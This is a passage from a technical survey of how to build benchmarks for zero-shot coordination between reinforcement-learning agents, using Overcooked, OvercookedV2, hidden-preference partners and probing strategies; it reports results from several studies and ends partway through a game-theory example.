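Other experiments support both explanations. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents in self-play across a huge variety of randomly generated kitchens, but not in the five original layouts. In those five, the agents did better with new partners than agents that had trained there, including some trained with a varied population of partners. No states passed from one agent to another during training, so this is better evidence that experience of many different kitchens helps agents work with new partners.

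Jha and colleagues also recognised that their agents might all share a habit, such as always going clockwise, and so get high cross-play scores without being able to work with anyone else. They therefore paired agents trained by different methods, and their own agents still did well. In games with 80 people, their agents scored higher than those trained with a population of partners, but lower than those trained by the best method designed for a single kitchen.

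Wide experience doesn't always remove the problem. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a simple foraging game in which two agents must go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained by Jha and colleagues' method coped with new goal positions, but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had trained with several partners as well as many goal positions. (The better agents also learned to predict the next state of the game, so the extra partners may not account for the whole difference.)

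Zhang and colleagues also looked for different habits among agents trained by self-play in many kitchens. When a cook in Coordination Ring stood in the bottom left corner with an onion, some agents preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. So habits can still differ in the layout where Gessler and colleagues' added states left the largest gap.

Despite these habits, Coordination Ring does not test adaptation, because its sensible partners all belong to one strategic equivalence class. The original layouts offer little else to learn about a partner. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that they have only onions and a single recipe, so the only uncertainty about a partner is spatial.

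A game with more conventions can produce a much larger gap. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a small grid where four agents start in the same cell and must spread out to four different goals, which they can divide in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with partners they had trained with and 77 with partners they had not, even though every agent could see the whole grid.

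Kang and colleagues then trained agents with partners that had learned to avoid certain states and so took different routes to the goals. These agents scored 982 in self-play and 957 with unfamiliar partners. Agents' habits seem to clash in this game, but suitable training can prevent almost all of the resulting drop in score. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from responding to partners and how much from seeing more of the grid, since varied partners provide both kinds of experience.

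Three further experiments could help separate the explanations:

- **Use outside partners.** An experimenter could test Gessler and colleagues' agents with new agents whose games had not supplied any of the starting states. If the improvement came from a habit shared within the group, it should shrink with partners that have other habits.
- **Change the source of the states.** The experimenter could place the cooks and ingredients at random, or give each agent a separate collection of starting states. If these worked as well as the shared collection, the improvement would not depend on sharing traces of one another's habits. A failure would be harder to interpret, because random placement might miss the situations that matter.
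- **Replace the partner when a pair gets stuck.** The experimenter could pause the game and put a copy of the tested agent in the partner's place. If the two copies got moving again, the agent could evidently handle that state, and the stranger's behaviour would be the likelier cause. If they stayed stuck, the state itself would be enough to explain the failure.

The last experiment is the most direct because it changes only the partner. In Coordination Ring, researchers could repeat it for each pair that still does badly after training with the added states.

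### Random starts and a check on broader training

A designer should randomise the starting state and then check that broader training alone doesn't solve the task. Random starts make it harder to win with a script, and training on them gives agents practice in more of the situations they will meet with unfamiliar partners.

The starting states still have to leave a task that agents can do. In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) found that about a quarter of their randomly generated kitchens were impossible to solve. They also retrained Jha and colleagues' agents and tested them in 32 new layouts. The agents averaged only 0.46 points, or about one soup in every 43 episodes, even though they were playing with familiar partners. If the partners had been strangers, an experimenter might easily have blamed them for the agents' failure to cope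 with the kitchen.

SMACv2 randomises the battle, so agents have to look at the battle but not necessarily at their partners. To make them look at their partners, a designer has to vary what the partners do, as Tessera and colleagues did with the cycles in their Prediction Game and the three-route task does with the partner's route.

To check whether broader training is enough, a designer can train an agent in self-play from many starting states and test it with partners it hasn't trained with. If it scores close to the informed ceiling, the task doesn't require training with varied partners. When Gessler and colleagues added starting states in their redesigned kitchens, large gaps remained, as a designer should hope.

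An agent can pass this check and still respond to its partner. Jha and colleagues' agents had trained only with copies of themselves, yet they collided with people less often than the other agents did, and people rated them the most adaptive. An agent can step aside when it sees someone coming by responding to the current state of the kitchen, without having learned anything lasting about that person.

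A stricter check uses an agent without memory. Such an agent can respond to where its partner is now, but can't work out the partner's habits from what it did earlier. If this agent matches an agent with memory when each plays with strangers, and both score close to the informed ceiling, the task doesn't require remembering how a partner behaves. If both do badly, the result may only mean that training failed to teach the agent with memory to use it.

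Some evidence already suggests that the original kitchens would fail this check. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without memory in 37 cooperative scenarios. Memory significantly improved the score in 16 of them, but in none of the five original Overcooked layouts. However, the agents were tested with their training partners, so they didn't need to discover their partners' habits during play. The same comparison would be more informative with unfamiliar partners who call for different responses.

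## Building partners with hidden preferences

Partners from separate training runs may all have the same preference. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where onion soup and tomato soup earn the same reward but tomatoes take more walking. When the researchers trained a pool of partners there using Strouse and colleagues' method, every partner cooked only onion soup. An agent that meets only these partners never has to adapt to one that prefers tomatoes.

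Most of the partners described below come from Hidden-Utility Self-Play (2023), a method that trains two players together. One maximises the ordinary task reward, and the other maximises a reward hidden from its teammate. If the hidden reward includes a bonus for using tomatoes, the second player becomes a partner that prefers to use tomatoes.

### A cook who likes tomatoes

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZSC-Eval*, turned this idea into a procedure for building test partners. At each step, the partner receives

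r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_mφ_m(s, a)

where s is the state of the game, a is the players' actions and r is the task reward. Each φ stands for one kind of event, such as putting an onion in a pot, and equals 1 when that event happens and 0 otherwise. The weight w is what the partner gains or loses each time. In the kitchen experiments no weight can exceed 20 in either direction, and at most three weights can differ from zero. These limits are meant to exclude very strange behaviour.

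The procedure has four steps:

1. The designer draws a set of weights at random.
2. The partner trains with a second agent. The partner receives r_w and the second agent receives only r. Each learns separately, ideally until neither could do better by changing its policy alone.
3. The designer stops the partner's training and keeps the second agent as an estimate of the partner's best response.
4. The tested agent plays with the partner without seeing the weights. Only the task reward counts towards its score.

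Suppose a partner in Distant Tomato gains 10 points for each tomato it puts in a pot and loses 10 for each onion. A delivered soup earns 20 points if its three ingredients are all the same kind, and nothing if they are mixed.

| What goes into the pot | Partner's reward | Tested agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Partner adds three onions | 20 − 30 = −10 | 20 |
| Partner adds three tomatoes | 20 + 30 = 50 | 20 |
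| Partner adds two tomatoes, agent adds a tomato | 20 + 20 = 40 | 20 |
| Partner adds two tomatoes, agent adds an onion | 0 + 20 = 20 | 0 |

The tested agent has no preference about which soup the pair makes, but it has to notice what its partner is making. Adding an onion helps a partner who cooks with onions but ruins the soup of a partner who doesn't.

Wang and colleagues keep the task reward in the formula to stop partners from sabotaging the game. Hidden-Utility Self-Play allowed a weight of zero on finished orders and a 10-point bonus for a "catastrophic placement", which means adding an ingredient that makes a valuable soup worthless. A partner with both settings would ruin soups on purpose, and any agent would do badly with it, even one that understood it perfectly.

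Keeping the task reward doesn't fully solve the problem. In their kitchen settings, Wang and colleagues multiplied the task reward by 1 or 0.1, so a soup may be worth only 2 points to a partner that gets 10 for picking up an onion. Such a partner might do best by piling onions on the counters. The researchers therefore discarded any candidate that couldn't deliver a single soup with its own best response.

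Some useless partners may still get through. *CooT* (2025), which follows the same procedure, lists a best-response score of zero for at least one partner in each of two layouts. It may be impossible to score with these partners, or training may have failed to find out how. Either way, a designer should remove them or train a better response, because a score of zero with them is not evidence about the tested agent.

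The preference also has to stay hidden. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated people for robots to feed, wash and scratch. The people differed in mobility and in how fast and how firmly they liked the robot to touch them. The preference was part of the shared reward, and the robot was given the preference as a list of seven numbers. A robot trained with five of these people did much worse with 625 others, almost entirely because it satisfied their preferences less well. This is a useful test of whether a robot can act on an unfamiliar preference, but the robot doesn't have to work out what the preference is.

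### Choosing partners by the help they need

Random reward weights produce many partners that behave almost identically, since the same behaviour can be the best way to earn many different rewards. Hidden-Utility Self-Play removes these duplicates by counting events in each partner's games and keeping partners whose counts differ. But partners that behave differently can still belong to the same strategic equivalence class, and so need the same help.

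Wang and colleagues instead compare the partners' best responses. For each partner i, they count how often each kind of event occurs in the behaviour of its best response, and put the counts in a list θᵢ. They build a similarity matrix K, whose entry for partners i and j is the dot product θᵢ · θⱼ, found by multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. They measure the diversity of a set of partners by the determinant of K.

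In the three-route task, let θ list the share of rounds in which the best response takes each route. A partner on the first route gives (1, 0, 0) and a partner on the second gives (0, 1, 0). Each list has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so the determinant is 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1. If both partners use the first route, but one walks quickly and the other slowly, all four dot products are 1. The determinant is then 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, so the slow walker adds nothing to the test even though it looks different.

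For two partners, the determinant is the square of the area of the parallelogram that their lists span. For more partners, it is the square of a volume, which is zero if one response is a weighted sum of the others. Wang and colleagues generated up to 194 candidates per kitchen and selected up to 30 of them as partners. There are too many possible sets to check them all, so their program draws sets at random, favouring those with large determinants, and keeps the best one it finds.

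The result depends heavily on which events the designer counts. In Coordination Ring, a clockwise cook and an anticlockwise cook may handle the same number of onions, plates and soups. The determinant is then zero, even if the two cooks need opposite responses from the agent. If the designer counts m kinds of event, the determinant is also zero for any set of more than m partners, so the designer can't use it to choose among larger sets.

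The determinant can also overstate how much partners differ in the responses they require. When a partner has several best responses, training finds one of them more or less by accident, so two partners with exactly the same best responses could seem to need different ones.

A designer can catch this by pairing every best response with every partner and tabulating the scores. If one response does well with all the partners, the test doesn't require adaptation, no matter how large the determinant is. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on ad hoc teamwork, includes such tables for its test partners.

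Even with varied partners, scores may not separate good agents from bad ones. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* compared seven training methods using 12 unfamiliar partners with preferences of this kind. The methods' average scores ranged from 55 to 249 in one layout, but only from 18 to 25 in another.

### Scripts, diversity training and skill

A script is the most transparent way to build a partner. The designer writes the partner's rule, so the partner's type is known exactly, and sometimes the designer can also write the best response to it. *JaxAHT* includes hand-written best responses to some scripted partners in a foraging game, where the scripts collect food in a fixed order, go after it greedily or wait for the other player. For most other partners, the library can only estimate the best possible score by training agents, and these estimates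 are often too low.

Scripts can also express a preference very strongly. The Hidden-Utility Self-Play paper includes a scripted cook for Distant Tomato that always tries to put tomatoes in the pot. Agents trained by three earlier methods averaged between 16 and 23 points with this cook, about one soup per game. An agent trained with a pool that included partners with hidden preferences, but not this script, averaged 278. By a measure based on event counts, the scripted cooks for this kitchen were on average much further from their nearest neighbours than the trained partners were from theirs.

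Writing scripts takes a lot of work in a complicated game, and a designer will tend to write only the habits that come to mind. Diversity methods instead train partners to differ from one another. One of these is BRDiv, short for best-response diversity. In the version in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), partner k learns to maximise

2 J(πₖ, πₖ) − 0.5 Σ J(πₖ, BRⱼ)

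where the sum runs over the best responses to all the other partners. A partner gains by doing well with a copy of itself and loses by doing well with an agent suited to someone else. With three partners in the three-route task, a partner that has a route to itself gets 2 × 5 − 0 = 10. If it shares its route with one of the others, it gets 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, so it pays to find an unused route.

A drawback of this objective is that a partner can also lower its score with strangers by refusing to cooperate with them. It might use its first move as a password and, for the rest of the game, avoid any player who doesn't give the right reply. The tested agent would then fail for not knowing the password, even if it could adapt to any sensible habit. Diversity methods also don't label the traits they produce, so the designer has to work out afterwards what each partner prefers.

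Partners can also differ in skill. The usual way to create this variation is to save copies of a partner at several points during its training. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses two kinds of population, each with 24 partners. The first kind has only eight independently trained agents, each saved as a final version and two earlier, less skilled ones. The second is built from nine preferences in three categories, with eight combinations per category.

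Partners of different skill, like the fast and slow cooks described earlier, often need the same help from the agent. When they do, adding slow cooks spreads out the scores without making the test depend more on adaptation. Skill matters more if a partner hasn't learned part of the job at all, because the agent then has to do that part.

Wang and colleagues include both levels by adding, for each selected partner, an earlier version that scores about half as much with the same best response. They found that current training methods came closer to the best possible score with weaker partners than with stronger ones, and that training with a larger pool helped less with the stronger ones. A test with mostly weak partners could therefore make an agent look better than it is.

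A preference can be hard to tell from a lack of ability. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, give the example of a person who leaves a bulky object for a household robot. The person may be unable to carry it or may just have other plans. In the kitchen, a cook who dislikes plates and a cook who can't carry them need the same response as long as the agent can take every plate. The difference matters when a soup is ready and the agent is busy, because only the first cook could step in. A game has to include moments like this to test whether an agent can tell the two cooks apart.

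Knowing a partner's abilities isn't enough to predict what it will do. Tisnikar and colleagues' program learned which jobs a simulated cook couldn't do and assigned it fewer of them. But for two of the three kinds of cook, the program's plans came hardly any closer to what the cook did, because there were many equally good ways to divide the remaining work.

### Stubborn partners and followers

The partner in the basic three-route task never changes its route. Suppose we replace it with a partner that starts on a random route and then copies the agent's route from the previous round. An agent that always takes the first route now has a one-in-three chance of matching in the first round and matches in all four rounds after that. It averages 4.33 points, the same as an agent that adapts to the original partner.

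If both players copy, they do badly. They match in every round if they happen to start on the same route, but otherwise they swap routes each time and never match. Their average score is a third of 5 points, or 1.67.

| | Stubborn partner | Copying partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent always takes the first route** | 1.67 | 4.33 |
| **Agent copies its partner's last choice** | 4.33 | 1.67 |

A test with only copying partners would rank these agents in the wrong order. With equal numbers of stubborn and copying partners, both agents would average 3.0.

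A better agent could average 4.0 with this mixed group. If the players match in the first round, the agent stays and they match in every round. If they don't, the agent has to guess whether to stay or switch, and it is right half the time. The partner's second choice then shows which kind of partner the agent has, and the players match in the last three rounds. The average is 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 3.5 = 4.0. The best fixed score is 3.0, so adapting adds 1 point here, compared with 2.67 points when every partner is stubborn.

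A partner that gives way late can still spoil the test. If it copies the agent only after two failed rounds, the agent that always takes the first route averages 3.67 and the agent that copies from the start still gets 4.33, so most of the difference between them is gone.

Something similar seems to have happened when people played in Distant Tomato. The researchers told them to score as high as they could, and warned in the paper that people with such instructions might adapt to the AI. The agent trained with hidden preferences, which had done more than ten times as well with the scripted tomato cook, now had no advantage. It averaged 332 points in one starting position and 306 in the other, while the agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method averaged 351 and 321. Still, only the agent trained with hidden preferences ever added tomatoes correctly to a pot that already had some, about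 1.4 times on average.

A hidden reward doesn't guarantee that a partner will be stubborn. Suppose the tested agent has put two onions in a pot, and the partner gains w points for adding a tomato and loses w for adding an onion. Adding the third onion completes a soup and gives the partner 20 − w in total. Adding a tomato ruins the soup and gives the partner w. If these are the only choices, a partner with w below 10 should add the onion. A trained partner may not do so, since it may never have met an agent that insisted on onions.

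Designers should check how stubbornly each partner keeps its hidden preference. They can pair the partner with agents that follow different fixed plans, such as always adding onions or always adding tomatoes, and see whether the partner's choices change. A partner that steps around the agent or waits for a free pot still counts as stubborn, as long as it keeps the preference being tested.

Testing an agent with followers can show whether it can lead. Sriraman and colleagues did this in a game where two players had to meet at one of four landmarks, some worth more than others. An agent trained only with stubborn partners earned 93 per cent of the best possible score with stubborn partners but 79 per cent with followers, because it often settled for the first landmark they could agree on. An agent trained with both kinds earned 96 per cent with stubborn partners and 89 per cent with followers.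 It headed for the most valuable landmark first and gave up on it only if its partner didn't come along.

In a repeated matching game where some conventions were worth more than others, two agents both did better with followers than with stubborn partners. The agent trained only with stubborn partners earned 48 per cent of the best possible score with them and 65 per cent with followers. The agent trained with both kinds earned 60 per cent with stubborn partners and 75 per cent with followers. It earned only 60 per cent with a copy of itself, so an agent that leads followers well doesn't necessarily work well with another leader.

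To measure whether an agent adapts, a designer should use partners that keep their preference throughout the episode, whatever the agent does. Partners that follow the agent's lead belong in a separate test with its own score. Averaging the two scores would let an agent make up for ignoring fixed preferences by meeting enough partners that follow it.

### Do built preferences resemble people's?

In principle, a hidden reward can produce any habit that depends only on the current state of the game. The proof, given with Hidden-Utility Self-Play, constructs a reward for each action that rises with the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. A player that maximises this reward, with some allowance for randomness, will reproduce the habit.

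This result doesn't cover people who change their behaviour as they learn about their partner. The reward in the proof may also need a separate value for every action in every state, but in practice designers assign values to a short list of events. So the proof doesn't show whether a cook with three random likes and dislikes behaves like anyone who might play the game.

Wang and colleagues compared their simulated partners with people indirectly. They collected usable data from 145 participants, who each played with seven agents in two kitchens. They ranked five training methods by how well their agents scored with people, then checked whether different sets of simulated partners put the methods in the same order. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means there is no relation.

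Plain self-play ranked last with people and with every set of simulated partners. Because this easy agreement raises all the correlations, the last two columns give the correlations for the other four methods alone, recalculated from the published ranks.

| Simulated partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring, four methods | Counter Circuit, four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
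| With hidden preferences | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Trained to imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.80 |

The partners with hidden preferences did best overall, and the self-play partners almost reversed the human order in Counter Circuit. But five methods can be ranked in only 120 ways, and 5 of these have a correlation of at least 0.90 with the human order, so a random ranking would do this well about 4 per cent of the time. With four methods, a random ranking would reach 0.80 one time in six. The perfect match in Counter Circuit is stronger evidence, because a random ranking would produce it one time in 120 with five methods, or one time in 24 with four.

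One of the five methods, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, trains agents with partners built in nearly the same way as the test partners, which could give it an unfair advantage. It came second with the test partners in Coordination Ring and third with people. This is consistent with an unfair advantage, but a difference of one place could easily be chance.

The participants also had a reason to accommodate the agents, because they received a bonus for scoring at least 160 points with any agent. So their scores reflect both how well the agents adapted to them and how well they adapted to the agents. A set of stubborn partners could predict the human ranking just because some agents are better cooks. The correlations support using these partners to predict which methods will score well with people, but they are much weaker evidence that the partners' preferences are realistic.

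Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 kitchen games by 15 people, who worked with an assistant that followed a fixed policy. The experimenters forbade certain actions in each game, such as handling vegetables, so they knew what each player could do. Players under the same restrictions still used different strategies. A program meant to infer the restrictions usually found no close match when it compared each game with a single planned solution, but it did much better when it compared the game with a varied set of solutions.

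People vary in ways that ability doesn't explain, but these recordings don't show whether the differences match the events designers reward. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their events need careful design by hand and may not fully represent the partners an agent will meet. A designer could test this by estimating event weights from some of the recorded games, building partners with those weights, and checking whether they act like the same people in the remaining games.

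## What the agent can observe and how it can find out

A hidden preference tests adaptation only if the agent can discover it before having to act on it. Otherwise, even a perfect learner will do no better than a fixed plan.

### What feedback is worth

In the sparse three-route task, only a match in the last round counts, so the earlier rounds are practice. Suppose the three partner types are equally likely and the experimenter decides what the agent learns from each practice round.

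With no feedback, the agent can only guess in the last round, and it succeeds one time in three.

Now suppose there is one practice round, after which the agent learns only whether the two players matched. The agent tries the first route. A third of the time this matches, and the agent takes the same route in the last round. Otherwise two routes remain, and it guesses right half the time. Its chance of success is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

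With a second practice round of this kind, the agent always succeeds. If the first route didn't match, it tries the second. If that matches, the partner takes the second route, and if not, the third.

If the agent sees which route the partner took, one practice round is enough. The table also gives results for the lopsided mix, in which 80 per cent of partners take the first route.

| Feedback before the last round | Success with equal thirds | Success with 80, 10 and 10 per cent |
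|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 80% |
| One round, match or mismatch only | 67% | 90% |
| Two rounds, match or mismatch only | 100% | 100% |
| One round, partner's choice shown | 100% | 100% |

The best fixed plan succeeds 33 per cent of the time when the mix is equal thirds and 80 per cent of the time when it is lopsided, regardless of the feedback. The value of adaptation is therefore zero in the top row.

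With n equally likely routes and k rounds of match-or-mismatch feedback, the best chance of success is (k + 1)/n, up to a maximum of 1. The agent can check one route per practice round, and its final guess covers one more. With ten routes, it needs nine practice rounds to be certain. If it can see the partner's choice, one round is still enough.

An agent that sees the partner's choice learns the same thing whatever it does. An agent that is told only whether the two choices matched has to try different routes. If it takes the first route in all four practice rounds, it learns no more than it did in the first round, and it succeeds at most two times in three. A designer who gives only this kind of feedback is also testing whether the agent explores.

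In a kitchen, the agent can see its partner's choices only while the partner is in view. A cook who fetches tomatoes and a cook who fetches onions may look the same if both walk round a corner first. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* describes an agent that keeps estimating where its unseen partner is and what the partner is likely to do, in the next few steps and in the longer run. During training, the researchers corrected these estimates using records of what the partner had done, but during play the agent had only its own view.

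This agent averaged 126 points with 12 unfamiliar partners in a ring-shaped layout, and the next best method averaged 77. In another layout the difference was only about one point. The researchers also changed how they generated training partners, so the estimates may not account for all of the improvement.

### A recipe that only one cook can see

Gessler and colleagues redesigned Overcooked after finding that the old kitchens mostly tested how agents coped with unfamiliar states. In OvercookedV2, each cook sees only the part of the kitchen within a set distance. The game draws a recipe at random, and a block in the kitchen displays it to any cook who is close enough. A soup earns points only if it matches the recipe. The designer can add a penalty for a wrong soup and randomise the cooks' starting positions.

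The new layouts put the recipe display where only one cook can see it, so the other has to learn the recipe some other way. A limited view wouldn't be enough by itself, because a cook might be able to walk over and look.

There are three families of layouts, each with a simple and a more complex version. In the *Grounded Coordination* layouts, a cook can press a button that displays the recipe for a while, but each press loses points. A signal is *grounded* if it gives reliable information whatever the sender intends. The button is grounded because it shows the recipe itself, whereas an onion left on a counter could mean anything. Agents trained together can avoid losing points on the button by inventing a private code with onions, which a stranger won't understand.

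The button is rather like the 0.9 lever, because using it earns a little less than a private code would but works with strangers. Two cooks could do fairly well if one always pressed it and the other always looked, without either learning anything about the other. To do better, they could use the button to teach each other a code and then stop using the button.

The *Test-Time Protocol Formation* layouts have no button, but the cooks receive a signal when they deliver the right soup, and they have to use it to work out a code during play. Suppose a simplified version has two recipes and picks one at random for each soup. The informed cook leaves either an onion or a plate on the counter, and the other cook doesn't know which stands for which recipe. The first soup is right half the time. Either way, the result reveals the code, so the other cook can get all the later soups right. Over ten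 soups the pair averages 9.5 correct, compared with 5 without feedback.

This works only if the informed cook keeps to its code after a wrong soup.

The *Demo Cook* layouts have no button and no delivery signal, so the uninformed cook has to treat its partner's actions as a demonstration. If the partner puts a certain ingredient in the pot, the recipe probably contains it. Adding an ingredient changes the soup, so strangers can understand the action without having agreed on a code.

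In Demo Cook, an agent can interpret the pot the same way with any competent partner. A high score can therefore show that the agent learns the recipe from its partner, but not that it learns anything about that partner's habits. The protocol layouts test adaptation more directly because the meaning of a signal depends on who sends it.

### How four training methods scored

Gessler and colleagues tested four methods in all six layouts, with ten training runs of each. The first two were ordinary self-play and self-play with added starting states. The third was other-play, Hu and colleagues' method of discouraging arbitrary conventions, with the recipe ingredients relabelled. The fourth was fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a pool of self-play agents and earlier versions of them. Each cell gives the average self-play score, then the average cross-play score.

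| Layout | Self-play | Added states | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
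| Demo Cook Wide | about 180 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

In recordings of the games, self-play agents signalled to each other by putting ingredients on the middle counter. When paired with unfamiliar partners, they stopped working or kept delivering the wrong soup, which explains the negative scores.

In the protocol layouts, no method averaged more than 23 points with unfamiliar partners. But each of the self-play partners in Test-Time Simple earned about 145 points with the agent it trained with, so an agent that knew each partner's code in advance could average at least that much. We can't tell how much an agent could earn if it had to learn the code during play. Feedback comes only after a delivery, so a pair that stops working never gets any.

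Fictitious co-play had the smallest gaps between self-play and cross-play scores, but mainly because its agents scored poorly in both. In Demo Cook Simple, they averaged 22 points in self-play and 1 in cross-play. Gessler and colleagues suggest that a larger pool of training partners might have helped.

Demo Cook Simple is also the layout where added starting states helped most. They raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112 and closed about 61 per cent of the gap, a larger share than in the old Coordination Ring. Much of this layout's difficulty therefore seems to be the kind the redesign was meant to remove.

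Tessera and colleagues tested whether agents in OvercookedV2 use information from their teammates. They measured whether one cook's observations and past actions improved predictions of the other cook's next action, compared with predictions based only on the other cook's own history. They found an improvement in 9 of the 11 OvercookedV2 layouts and 1 of the 5 original layouts, so the redesign seems to make information pass between the cooks.

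Yet memory didn't significantly improve the score in any of the 11 layouts. As in the old kitchens, the agents played only with their training partners, so they could settle on a code during training and then respond to each signal as it appeared.

### Later results on Demo Cook Simple

In October 2026, Benintendi and colleagues reported that their joint-attention agents, which can see where their partner's network is attending, averaged 132 points in Demo Cook Simple cross-play, where partners come from other training runs. The method that strongly rewards random behaviour averaged 125 at its best setting, other-play 117, and ordinary self-play 104.

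The 85-point gap between the 132 and the 47 that other-play scored in 2025 can't all be credited to joint attention, because other-play itself rose by 70 points between the two experiments. The earlier agents received their view as a patch on an otherwise blank map of the whole kitchen, and they formed habits tied to particular places. Benintendi and colleagues centred the view on the agent, which removed many of these habits, so they don't treat the old score as directly comparable.

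The fair comparison is between joint attention, which scored 132, and other-play, which scored 117, and it is not decisive. Each method had 12 training runs, and the standard errors were 3 points for joint attention and 11 for other-play, so the difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error. Joint attention's lead over the method that rewards random behaviour is even smaller.

Joint attention had little opportunity to help here. The two cooks' views overlapped in only 262 of 400 steps, and when they did, they shared about 11 of the 50 cells in each view. An agent received its partner's attention only for cells in its own view, so that the attention couldn't reveal the hidden recipe. In one recorded episode, the informed cook returned to the pot with an ingredient, and the other cook's attention moved to that ingredient.

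*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* uses OvercookedV2 layouts to test agents that learn from the history of play. Benintendi and colleagues didn't test the protocol layouts, where strangers had done worst.

### When finding out costs too much

An agent may never learn to watch its partner, even when the partner's actions show what it prefers. *ColorGrid* (Risukhin, Rao and colleagues, 2025) places two agents on a large grid scattered with blocks of three colours. One colour earns points for both agents and the other two lose points. The leader knows which colour is good, and the follower has to infer it from what the leader collects. The good colour changes about every 48 steps on average, so the follower also has to notice the change quickly.

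The experimenters trained followers with an already skilled leader and varied the rewards. The followers collected every block when collecting at random earned points on average, and none when it lost points. They learned to favour the right colour only when random collecting broke even, and they still made mistakes.

The leader revealed the same information in all three cases. With three equally common colours, collecting blocks at random averages zero reward if the penalty for a wrong block is half the reward for a right one, so a modest change to the penalty could decide whether an agent seems able to read its partner. The comparison used a single random seed, so the exact pattern may not be reliable. Still, a designer who sets the penalty for pressing OvercookedV2's button or for a wrong soup should try several values before concluding that an agent can't learn from its partner.

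### Probing a partner

Sometimes an agent can learn what a partner can do only by trying something. Sriraman and colleagues give the example of two strangers who need a common language. One may try several and watch how well the other copes with each.

In a game, *probing* means departing from the partner's current convention to see whether the partner will follow. Suppose the partner is using a convention worth 1 point per round and may be able to use another worth 2. Players who don't match score nothing. If the agent tries the better convention for three rounds, it gives up 3 points. In a 20-round game, if the partner then switches, they earn an extra point in each of the remaining 17 rounds. Probing therefore raises the expected score if the chance of a switch is above 3/17, or about 18 per cent. In a five-round game, probing lowers the score even if the partner switches, because the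 two remaining rounds recover only 2 of the 3 points.

ConventionPlay, the method of Sriraman and colleagues, trains agents to probe in three stages:

1. The researchers train many agents by self-play, pair them all with one another, and group together those that get similar scores with the same partners. Each group counts as a convention.
2. They train a set of followers. Each follower learns to adapt to a random selection of the conventions, but never to all of them.
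3. They train the final agent with both the self-play agents, which stick to one convention, and the followers.

The final agent gets no reward for probing as such, only for the joint score.

In games where the partner stuck to the least valuable convention, agents trained by most other methods matched it within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay agents kept trying alternatives for three to six rounds. In a test that measured only early agreement, the ConventionPlay agents would look like the slower learners.

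The table compares ConventionPlay with fictitious co-play in three tasks where every convention has a different value. In the first, the players choose matching actions over 20 rounds. In the second, they meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, called Task-Relay, they build an object by applying tools in one of five possible ways. Scores are normalised, and higher is better.

| Task | Stubborn partners: fictitious co-play | Stubborn partners: ConventionPlay | Followers: fictitious co-play | Followers: ConventionPlay |
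|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Landmarks | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

Many stubborn partners insist on a low-value convention, so a score of 37 with them isn't necessarily poor. In Task-Relay, agents trained by other methods often got stuck when paired with followers because each waited for the other to commit.

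Sriraman and colleagues say that probing lowers performance by 0 to 5 per cent with stubborn partners and raises it by 10 to 50 per cent with followers. Their results are a little more mixed. In a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions differ in value, ConventionPlay scored 74 with stubborn partners, while the best other method scored 81. When matching actions with followers, one other method came within 5 points of ConventionPlay, though it did much worse with stubborn partners.

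The researchers also tested followers that adapt for a limited number of steps and then repeat their last action for the rest of the game. When the adaptation period was short, ConventionPlay did slightly worse than the leading alternatives. With such a partner, the agent has to find out what the partner can do before the agent's own early moves determine which action the partner will repeat.

### Early moves that can't be undone

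*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) uses a small game to show how exploring can ruin the outcome. In each of infinitely many rounds, Alice chooses a row and Bob chooses a column. The table gives Alice's payoff in each round.

| | Bob plays 1 | Bob plays 2 | Bob plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays 1** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Alice plays 2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

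Bob is one of two types. The first type plays 1 as long as Alice plays 1, but if she ever plays 2, he plays 3 for the rest of the game. The second type follows the same rule with 1 and 2 swapped. Bob's action 3 is safe but mediocre, and it gives Alice a payoff of 1 whatever she does.

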